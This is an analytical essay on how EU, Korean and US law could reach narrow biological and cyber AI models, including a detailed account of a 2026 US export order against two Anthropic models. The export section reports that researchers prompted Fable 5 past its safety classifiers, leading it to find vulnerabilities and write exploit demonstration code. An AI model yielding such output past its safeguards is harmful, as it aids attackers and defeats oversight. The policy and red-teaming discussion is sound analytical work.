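One argument treats protein sequences as language. The order of amino acids gives a protein its properties, much as the order of words gives a sentence its meaning, and ESM3 processes and generates such sequences. Paragraph 17 does not specify human language. The phrase "natural language" appears in the guidelines, but Hopkins points out that it is in a non-exhaustive list of examples. The Commission also treats program code as text, which gives the argument some further support because it shows that language need not be something people speak.

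The other way is to accept breadth within biology as significant generality. Hopkins argues that ESM3 stores much biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, structure and function, which resembles the Commission's account of why language models are general. Biological models also combine well. One might generate a genome that a second assesses, and the pair could be far more capable than either alone. Hopkins compares this with image generators, which the Commission is willing to treat as general-purpose despite their narrower abilities, because people can use flexible content for many tasks.

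### The case for a narrow reading

The comparison between proteins and language would also cover chess, since players record games as strings of letters and numbers that a model could learn to read and write. Yet the Commission excludes a chess model from its indicative test. To include proteins and exclude chess, it would need a reason other than the use of symbols in a meaningful order. The reasons in paragraph 19 fit proteins poorly, because nobody can use a protein sequence to discuss a contract or explain a plan. Program code is a harder case, but people write code to instruct computers on almost any subject.

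Breadth within biology is a better argument, but it has a similar problem. A weather model may forecast rain, wind, temperature and storm paths, which a meteorologist would consider distinct tasks. If variety within a field were enough, many specialist models that the Commission wants to exclude would qualify. A supporter of the broad reading could answer that proteins matter to medicine, agriculture and industry, so ESM3's uses are more varied than its outputs. But the Act sets a requirement for the range of tasks a model can perform and deals separately with the range of products that can use it.

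For the same reason, the argument about combining models does little to show that ESM3 is general. It supports the claim that ESM3 fits into larger systems, but ESM3 already meets that part of the definition.

The narrow reading is stronger under the Commission's published guidelines. Qureshi and colleagues agree, finding that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. The Act's own wording is less restrictive because it contains no language requirement, and the guidelines accept that each model needs an individual assessment and that only the Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. A court could therefore find that ESM3's large version is general-purpose, though it would have to give "significant generality" a meaning that few of the Act's examples support.

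### The research exemption

Article 2(6) exempts even general-purpose models from the Act if they were specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Hopkins considers the exemption narrow and concludes that the large version of ESM3 does not qualify, because it was also for commercial use.

That was a sound judgement about EvolutionaryScale, a company that sold access to its models and planned specialised versions for drug design. Three days after Hopkins's article appeared, however, the team's move to Biohub was announced. Biohub, the new provider, is a non-profit, its platform is free, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) states that its services are intended for scientific research.

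The change of owner probably doesn't exempt ESM3, since the exemption depends partly on why the developer made the model, and EvolutionaryScale made it with customers in mind. The MIT licence on the open version also lets drug companies use it commercially. A model that Biohub trained from the start for scientists would have a stronger claim to the exemption. Biohub could also argue, as a university laboratory might, that it had never put such a model on the market. The Commission might then be unable to regulate a hazardous protein model, however broadly it read "general-purpose".

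### Designating ESM3 on a broad reading

Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies, two of which need no new legislation. They think the easiest one in the short term is for the Commission to decide that ESM3 is general-purpose and then designate it as having systemic risk.

The Commission would have to win two arguments. The first is about generality, and the Commission could base it on the exception in paragraph 20 of its guidelines. This would help in court because the Commission could argue that it was following the guidelines. EU judges have held in competition cases that it cannot depart from its own guidelines in an individual case without giving good reasons.

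The second argument, that ESM3 is equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models in capabilities or impact, is harder to make. Qureshi and colleagues rely on ESM3's leading position in protein design and its possible use in a biological attack. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they have not tested them with measurements. They also rated ESM3-open, whose developers had removed most of what it might have learned about viruses.

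Even with better evidence that it is dangerous, ESM3 might not meet the EU definition. It cannot write software or hold a conversation, so it would match the most advanced models only if the Commission compared biological capabilities alone, which the Act may not allow.

Hopkins's more practical objection to proceeding model by model is that the AI Office might treat similar models differently, and that a model nobody brought to its attention would remain unregulated. A single designation would still have some value as a test case, because if the provider challenged it, the EU courts could interpret "significant generality".

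### Revising the guidelines

Hopkins prefers new guidance for biological models, and Qureshi and colleagues would combine it with a designation. The Commission can revise its guidelines without the agreement of the European Parliament or the member states. Qureshi and colleagues were still working from the July 2025 guidelines when they made their proposal in May 2026.

The proposals differ in which models they would cover. The table compares the open and large versions of ESM3 with the 6-billion-parameter ESMC model.

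| Change to the guidelines | ESM3-open | ESM3, large | ESMC 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count protein sequences as language, keep 10^23 | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Drop the language requirement, keep 10^23 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accept breadth within one field, at any compute | Possibly | Probably | Possibly |

It is debatable whether ESMC would meet the indicative test under the first change, because its main use is to represent proteins for other software. It can predict missing amino acids, but Biohub presents ESM3 as the generative model of the two. Dropping the language requirement would avoid that question, but large weather and chess models would then also meet the test. Their developers would have to show that the models were too narrow to be general-purpose.

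Only the third change could bring ESM3-open under the definition. It is the hardest to write, because the Commission would have to explain how many tasks are enough and what makes two tasks distinct. Structure prediction and function labelling look like different tasks to a biologist, but a court might see both as parts of describing a protein. Without a compute figure, university groups with small models would also have to work out whether they were covered.

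None of these changes would impose safety duties by itself. Training the large version of ESM3 took about a ninth of the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If it counted as an ordinary general-purpose model, its provider would not have to assess whether it could help someone make a weapon. That duty would still require a designation, although the scientific panel could alert the Commission to the model. Because ESM3 went on the market before August 2025, its provider would probably have until August 2027 to comply.

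The Commission also cannot use guidelines to widen the Act. If a provider challenged a decision that relied on a new definition of generality, the Court of Justice would apply Article 3(63) and could reject the Commission's interpretation. A moderate revision that covered models with several well-documented abilities, such as the large version of ESM3, would be more likely to survive a challenge than one that covered every protein tool. The moderate revision would probably still exclude RFdiffusion, which does little besides generate protein structures.

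## Powers to add listed uses or withdraw unsafe AI systems

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, but the AI Act also regulates AI systems, whatever kind of model they run on. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, and national authorities can investigate systems that endanger people and take some of them off the market. Either power might reach a narrow model through the software built around it.

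A developer that publishes only weights could object that it has supplied a model, not a system. The Act's recitals describe a model as a component that needs others, such as a user interface, to become a system. Most open models come with code that runs them, so an authority could probably answer the objection.

### Adding a use to Annex III

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use by delegated act if two conditions are met (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*). The systems must be intended for use in one of the eight areas already in the annex, and they must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. In judging the risk, the Commission has to consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether it is reversible and how well other EU laws deal with it. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article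 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission accepts that it has some discretion here, but rules out adding a use merely because the technology is new or the public is worried.

A model that designs viruses could well meet the second condition, but it fails the first because none of the eight areas relates to designing organisms. The Commission cannot add a ninth area by delegated act. Only the European Parliament and the Council can do that, by amending the Act.

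The Commission has slightly more scope to add offensive cyber systems. Critical infrastructure is one of the areas, so it could perhaps add systems intended to find exploitable flaws in the control software of power or water networks. Law enforcement is another, so it might also be able to add hacking tools made for the police. But both entries would depend on the provider's stated purpose. A company selling the hypothetical 3-billion-parameter cyber model could keep it off the list by describing it as a tool for finding flaws in software generally.

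The power also cannot have any effect before 2 December 2027, when the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III, including Article 7 itself, start to apply.

### How the Commission reviews the list

Under Article 112, the European Commission must assess every year whether the list of uses needs amending, but its first report on new areas is not due until 2 August 2028, with further reports every four years, according to its *Article 112* page. The Commission can propose an amendment sooner, and the EU can legislate quickly. A package of changes to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 was in force by 27 July 2026.

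The first yearly report, published in May 2026, left new areas for the 2028 review. For the existing areas, the Commission consulted the member states, collected 547 responses from the public and industry, and reviewed 3,791 incidents recorded in an OECD database between January 2024 and May 2025. About a fifth of the respondents wanted additions to Annex III. Most of the topics the Commission chose to monitor were social, such as therapy chatbots, debt collection and insurance. The report does not mention biological design. Its closest reference to dangerous materials is one member state's suggestion to cover AI that decides who gets a permit to handle chemicals or explosives.

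This is partly because the Commission set aside hypothetical incidents and looked closely only at harm that had happened or was reasonably likely. Although that method is sensible for finding out whether hiring software discriminates, it is a poor way to find a hazard that might cause no harm for years and then kill a great many people.

One member state suggested that the EU consider banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The European Commission thought existing law seemed to cover the risk sufficiently, citing the EU's directive on attacks against information systems among other laws, and marked the issue for monitoring. The directive makes it a crime to supply a program designed primarily for such attacks, if the supplier intends people to use it that way. A prosecutor could use this offence against a criminal selling malware, but the directive gives no regulator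 the power to test or withdraw a tool whose developer meant it for defenders.

### Investigating a system that presents a risk

Articles 79 to 82 give powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale are safe and lawful. Under the test in Article 79, which comes from general product law, a system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is acceptable, given its intended purpose or its reasonably foreseeable use. This test is wider than the one for Annex III because it covers foreseeable uses that the developer never intended.

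The European Commission's *Article 79* page gives the procedure:

1. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the authority finds a breach, it must require the operator to correct the system, withdraw it or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
3. If the operator does not act, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled, and notify the Commission and the other member states.
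4. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must take restrictive measures too.

If another member state objects to the measure, or the Commission considers it contrary to EU law, Article 81 requires the Commission to decide whether the measure was justified, normally within six months. The time limits are shorter for practices that Article 5 bans.

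So an authority may start the procedure because of a danger, but it can order a withdrawal only if it finds a breach. Very few duties apply to a narrow system that is not on any list. One, in Article 50, requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video as artificial. An authority might conceivably argue that a genome written out in letters is text, but the provider could then comply by labelling it. A recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces confirms the narrow scope, reserving the procedure for high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk.

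Article 80 applies when a provider decides that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists the system's use, for instance because the system does only preparatory work. An authority can overrule the provider, but it cannot use Article 80 to make a system high-risk if Annex III does not list its use.

Of the four, only Article 82 allows an order against a system that breaches no duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, an authority that finds a system compliant but still dangerous must require the operator to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews the measure. Somebody worried about a hazardous narrow model would want this power, but it covers only high-risk systems.

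In an emergency, it would be worth an authority arguing that it can remove any AI system dangerous enough, listed or not, but a provider would have a good chance of defeating that argument in court. The argument relies on Article 74, reproduced on Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* page on the Act, which applies the EU's general market surveillance regulation to AI systems within the Act's scope. Under that regulation, authorities must withdraw, recall or prohibit products that present a serious risk, and the duty is not expressly tied to a breach. However, the regulation does not apply where a product law has more specific rules with the same objective. Article 82 looks like such a rule, and it would be odd for lawmakers to have limited it to high-risk systems if authorities could already act against any AI system.

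Two exclusions in Article 2 of the Act, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces, may prevent Article 79 from applying at all. The research exemption covers systems as well as models. The other exclusion covers systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Most leading biological tools have open weights, so many of them could be outside Article 79, depending on their licences.

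### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the simplification law adopted in July, left Article 7, Articles 79 to 82, Article 112 and Annex III unchanged. It postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026, and narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in the other route to high-risk status. That route runs through product laws, such as those for medical devices and lifts, and was never likely to include research software.

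Under a third change, the Commission's AI Office now generally supervises AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, in place of the national authorities. The AI Office would supervise a hacking tool that a large laboratory built on its own language model, while a national authority would still supervise a specialist virus-design tool. The AI Office gains powers to inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties, but it still cannot find a company non-compliant unless the company has breached the Act.

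The European Union added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, which applies from 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers a system whose design, training or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The ban can reach narrow models because it has no computing threshold or test of generality, and the provider's stated purpose does not by itself determine whether a system is covered. The recitals also discuss how a provider's safeguards should take account of an open-source release.

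This is close to a capability trigger, and it shows that EU lawmakers can write one for a specific harm. A similar rule could cover systems that reliably design more dangerous viruses. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can see whether an image generator produces a nude picture, but showing that a designed virus would work may require making it.

### The General Product Safety Regulation

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, is a fallback for products whose safety is not covered by a more specific law. It requires businesses to sell only safe products and lets authorities order the withdrawal or recall of dangerous ones. It works as a catch-all clause because a product does not have to be on a list to be covered. Recital 166 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) calls it a "safety net" for product-related AI systems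 that are not high-risk.

The regulation fits research software badly because it covers only items intended for consumers or likely to be used by them. A consumer is someone acting outside their trade or profession, so scientists using a protein design tool at work are not consumers. An authority could argue that hobbyists can also download an open model, but it would have to show that they were likely to use it, not just that they could.

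The regulation also defines a product as an "item" without mentioning software, while the EU's newer directive on product liability explicitly names software. It is therefore debatable whether weights and code qualify on their own. Like the AI Act, the regulation applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which would give a university laboratory a defence.

An authority would also have to show that the model was unsafe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Product safety law mostly deals with products that hurt people by accident, such as toys that choke children and chargers that catch fire. A kitchen knife is a safe product, although people can be stabbed with one. A model that helps a criminal make a virus is more like the knife, because the harm comes from deliberate misuse.

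### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed in December 2025 as COM(2025) 1022, is mainly meant to strengthen the biotechnology industry, but it includes measures against misuse. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal would impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines that synthesise DNA and RNA. The firm describes a much weaker measure for AI models in biology, under which an Advisory Group on Biosecurity would monitor their risks. This monitoring could give the Commission evidence for a later law, but it would not allow anyone to order a developer to test a model or take it down.

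The screening duties would still reduce the danger from such models, because most people who want to make a designed virus would need to buy its genetic material or a machine that produces it. The protein designers who think the hazard lies in making a molecule would want the law to act at this step. Screening that looks for similarity to known pathogens is less reliable, because a good design model might produce an unfamiliar sequence that does the same harm.

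The proposal was still before the European Parliament in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In late May the European Commission (2026) issued a staff working document to supplement it. Nothing suggests the proposal had become law by early December, so for now no authority can use it. The Commission was also expected to propose a second Biotech Act in 2026, on industrial biotechnology and manufacturing.

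### South Korea's extendable list

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, also regulates AI by area of use. It imposes duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, hiring and student assessment. However, the last item on its list, (k), adds other areas with a significant impact on human life, physical safety and basic human rights, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". This wording is from the English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

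Unlike the European Commission, the South Korean government can therefore add a whole new area without going back to the legislature. A decree could list designing viruses or finding software flaws, and a narrow model of any size used for that work could then qualify. According to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *Determining High-Impact Artificial Intelligence*, the government's guidelines require both that the system be used in a listed area and that it be likely to have a significant impact on life, safety or rights. So a decree on virus design would not automatically cover harmless tools in the same field.

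The government issued an enforcement decree alongside the Act, which the law firm Shin & Kim summarises, but there is no known extension to biological design or offensive cyber work. The duties are also fairly light. Operators of high-impact AI must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. The science ministry can order them to stop or correct a breach, and an operator that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Because the order depends on a breach, as in the EU, the ministry would have no obvious power to withdraw a dangerous model whose developer had met all its duties.

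### A downloadable virus-design model

Suppose a small European company develops a model that designs viruses to carry gene therapies into human cells, and publishes the weights and code under an open-source licence. A government laboratory then finds that the model can also redesign a common human virus to escape the immunity people already have, and warns the national market surveillance authority.

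| Provision | Does it reach the model? | What the authority could order |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 7 | No, the use is in none of the eight areas | Nothing, since the power is the Commission's |
| Article 79 | Probably not, because of the open-source exclusion | Withdrawal or recall, but only after finding a breach |
| Article 80 | No, the use is not in Annex III | Nothing |
| Article 81 | Only if there is already a national measure | Nothing itself, since the Commission reviews other authorities' measures |
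| Article 82 | No, the system is not high-risk | Nothing |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Doubtful | Withdrawal, recall or public warnings, if it applies |
| Proposed Biotech Act | Not in force | Nothing yet |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, if the company offered the model there | Only if a decree added the area | Correction of a breach |

The authority's best legal option might be the General Product Safety Regulation, despite its problems. In practice, the authority would probably call the company and ask it to take the model down. Many developers would agree, and the authority could warn the public if one refused. Export control is separate and has its own tests for when a developer needs a licence.

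Under a commercial licence, the open-source exclusion would no longer apply, so the authority could open an evaluation under Article 79 and demand documents. But it would most likely find that the company had complied with its few duties, and would have to close the case.

The result would be different if lawmakers had added biological design to Annex III and the high-risk rules were in force. The open-source exclusion does not protect high-risk systems, and the company could hardly claim to have built a gene therapy product solely for research. Under Article 82, the authority could then require the company to stop distributing the model, even if the company had met every requirement. General market surveillance law would also let the authority require websites to remove the listing if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. A university laboratory that had made the same model purely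 for other scientists could still rely on the research exclusion, so the authority could only ask it to stop distributing the model.

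## The June 2026 US export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two named AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their developer, the US company Anthropic, withdrew both worldwide for almost three weeks. The models are general-purpose rather than narrow, but Commerce acted under general powers over exports, not an AI statute. Those powers have no computing threshold, test of generality or list of AI uses, so they might also reach a narrow model.

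### The reported bypass and the letter of 12 June

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block dangerous uses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past some of these safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

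An administration official explained the order in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed officials, who asked Anthropic to pause the release but could not persuade it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a similar account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

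The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter revising or rescinding it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

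The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whose access Commerce had not restricted.

### How serious the bypass was

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Two days after the letter, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

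Anthropic disagreed from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as narrow and the flaws it had revealed as minor and already known. The statement argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such techniques, so withdrawing models on this evidence would stop nearly all new releases.

The company later ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, this particular bypass gave an attacker nothing that other models didn't already offer, and restricting Fable 5 did not take the ability away from anyone.

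These are the most detailed tests anyone has made public, but Anthropic had an interest in the result, and its statement of 12 June had not mentioned the exploit code. The tests also don't fully resolve the government's worry. Fable 5 contains the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials may have feared that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, although it expected someone to find one eventually.

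Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. At a July House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), he denied that the decision had rested on a phone call from Amazon and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce office, which tests models. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still leave a risk that officials won't accept, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the evaluation.

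### The partial release and the withdrawal of the controls

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that the company's talks with the government had produced "significant progress". Anthropic described the approved organisations as US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded model, stayed under the original restriction, presumably because Anthropic wanted to offer it to hundreds of millions of unvetted people.

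Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick based the decision on a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In export law, diversion means that an item reaches a user or use that the controls are meant to block. Fable 5 was back online the next day.

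By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company made four promises to the government as well:

- to give government evaluators early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- to notify officials quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
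- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce probably could not enforce the commitments. It can attach binding conditions to an export licence, but it had dropped the licence requirement. Anthropic's reason to keep the commitments would be the possibility of another letter. The company also kept coordinating with the government over which other partners would get Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

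### How a letter can impose a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce power over exports of civilian goods, software and technology that might also have military uses. BIS sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. Many products that these regulations cover are not on the control list and don't normally need a licence. Part 744 of the regulations adds licence requirements based on who will use a product and for what, so an unlisted product can still need one.

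Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS inform a person that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user". These end users are the intelligence services of armed forces in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, provides for controls, including interim controls, on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

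Commerce uses an is-informed letter to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. BIS can send one without publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS had used these letters fairly often for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and often followed them with a public rule. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before BIS published general controls on advanced chips.

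Lutnick relied on the deemed-export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled designs to an Indian engineer in a California office is legally an export to India. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States.

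The letter in effect designated two models from one company. It resembled the emergency orders that members of Congress have since proposed, except that it had no time limit.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Anthropic's customers send prompts to a server and receive answers, but they do not receive the model's weights. Lutnick's order was fully lawful only if this exchange counts as an export.

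BIS had long taken the opposite view of hosted software. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes BIS advisory opinions under which a company could let people abroad use software on a US server without exporting it, as long as the company made sure they could not download the software or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three opinions on cloud services, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies relied on and were still on the BIS website at the time of the order.

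A bill pending in Congress at the end of June 2026 also seems to assume that BIS lacked this power. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend the 2018 act to foreigners' remote access to controlled US technology. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS would need new authority. The bill is reasonable evidence of how lawmakers understood the 2018 act, but it isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt. A court would look mainly at what Congress enacted in 2018.

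Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

| What Commerce controls | Who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone sending the weights abroad or giving them to foreign staff | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs | A company whose model gives foreigners controlled information | Most answers contain none |
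| All access to the running model | A company with any foreign users | BIS had treated hosted software as outside its rules |

Control of the weights has the firmest legal basis, because the weights are the technology itself. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers but not the public, and the company might have needed some of those researchers to repair the safeguards.

A more inventive theory treats the order as a control on outputs. The regulations cover "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. An answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool could arguably qualify. This theory fits the old opinions quite well, since BIS never exempted hosted software that gave its users controlled technology. But it would justify restricting only answers of that kind. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all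 access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block such answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Lutnick restricted the models themselves, and the essay finds nothing in the letter about particular outputs or which controlled items they might help someone make. The essay also doubts that a user's access counts as a "release". Under the regulations, technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in a spoken or written exchange. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access. A user chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or source code.

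Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering, in which a skilled programmer works backwards from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to something like the original source code. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so the possibility of laborious extraction does not seem to be enough to trigger the rule.

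That comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, even though the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. For users overseas, the simpler objection is that Anthropic did not send the model anywhere.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but his position is fairly close to the Harvard essay's. Both pieces accept that Commerce can probably control weights, but give little support to a ban on all foreign use. Rozenshtein's article appeared on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer which provisions Commerce was using. Even then, he described the claim that remote use is an export as far from clear. Under the published rules, the ban on all foreign use was a weak part of the order.

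It was also unclear whether the models were the kind of item that the export regulations control. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Mayer Brown points out that even that rule covered weights, and that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. Lutnick also did not identify the item that the models were supposedly "necessary" to develop, produce or use. The regulations also exempt published software, which could matter more for models with open weights.

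Sanctions law would not have been an easier route. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard essay, the Act is an even weaker legal basis than export law.

### A military-intelligence clause applied to every foreigner

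Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of a short list of countries. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign national, including civilians from countries not on the list, such as Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

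The government's best argument would probably be the risk of diversion to a prohibited user, which section 744.22(b) covers. A military intelligence service could open an account in a friendly country or under a false name, so a ban limited to China and Russia might have been easy to evade if Anthropic could not tell its users apart. But an intelligence service could just as easily pose as an American, and the order left Americans free to use the models. The risk of diversion is therefore a clearer reason for better identity checks than for treating citizens and foreigners differently.

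Section 4817 has a wider scope, since it isn't limited to particular countries, and it expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one form of interim control. The difficulty is that its controls apply to emerging technologies that agencies have already identified together, through a process that includes a period for public comment. Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, on what authority it had skipped it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

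Kessler answered part of this in July, when he told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. This explains how BIS handles letters in general, but not whether it may use one under section 4817 for a technology that the agencies have not yet identified.

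### Secrecy, short notice and equal treatment

The public learned what was in the letter because Bloomberg obtained it. Is-informed letters are confidential by design. That makes some sense when BIS warns an exporter about one suspicious buyer, whom publicity would alert, but less sense for a product that millions of people are using. Anthropic's customers lost access without an official explanation, and other developers could not tell whether BIS might restrict their models too.

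Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. If Sacks's account of the failed request is accurate, officials had raised the problem beforehand. The House members asked when the government had first contacted the company and whether it had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem.

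They also asked which criteria Commerce had applied, whether it had tested all models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Lutnick's public explanation was little help with these questions, and it gave other developers nothing they could turn into a test to run before a release. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

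Some evidence supports the complaint that the government singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's decision. A federal judge in California found that it was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's (2026) *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Those rulings concern another department using other powers, so they are weak evidence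 of Lutnick's motives.

The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests a less personal explanation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June, the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI did so at the government's request, and no is-informed letter to the company is known. Perhaps officials wanted similar restraint from both companies and used legal force only on the one that had refused. That would make the order less arbitrary, but it would also mean that a "voluntary" request carried a threat.

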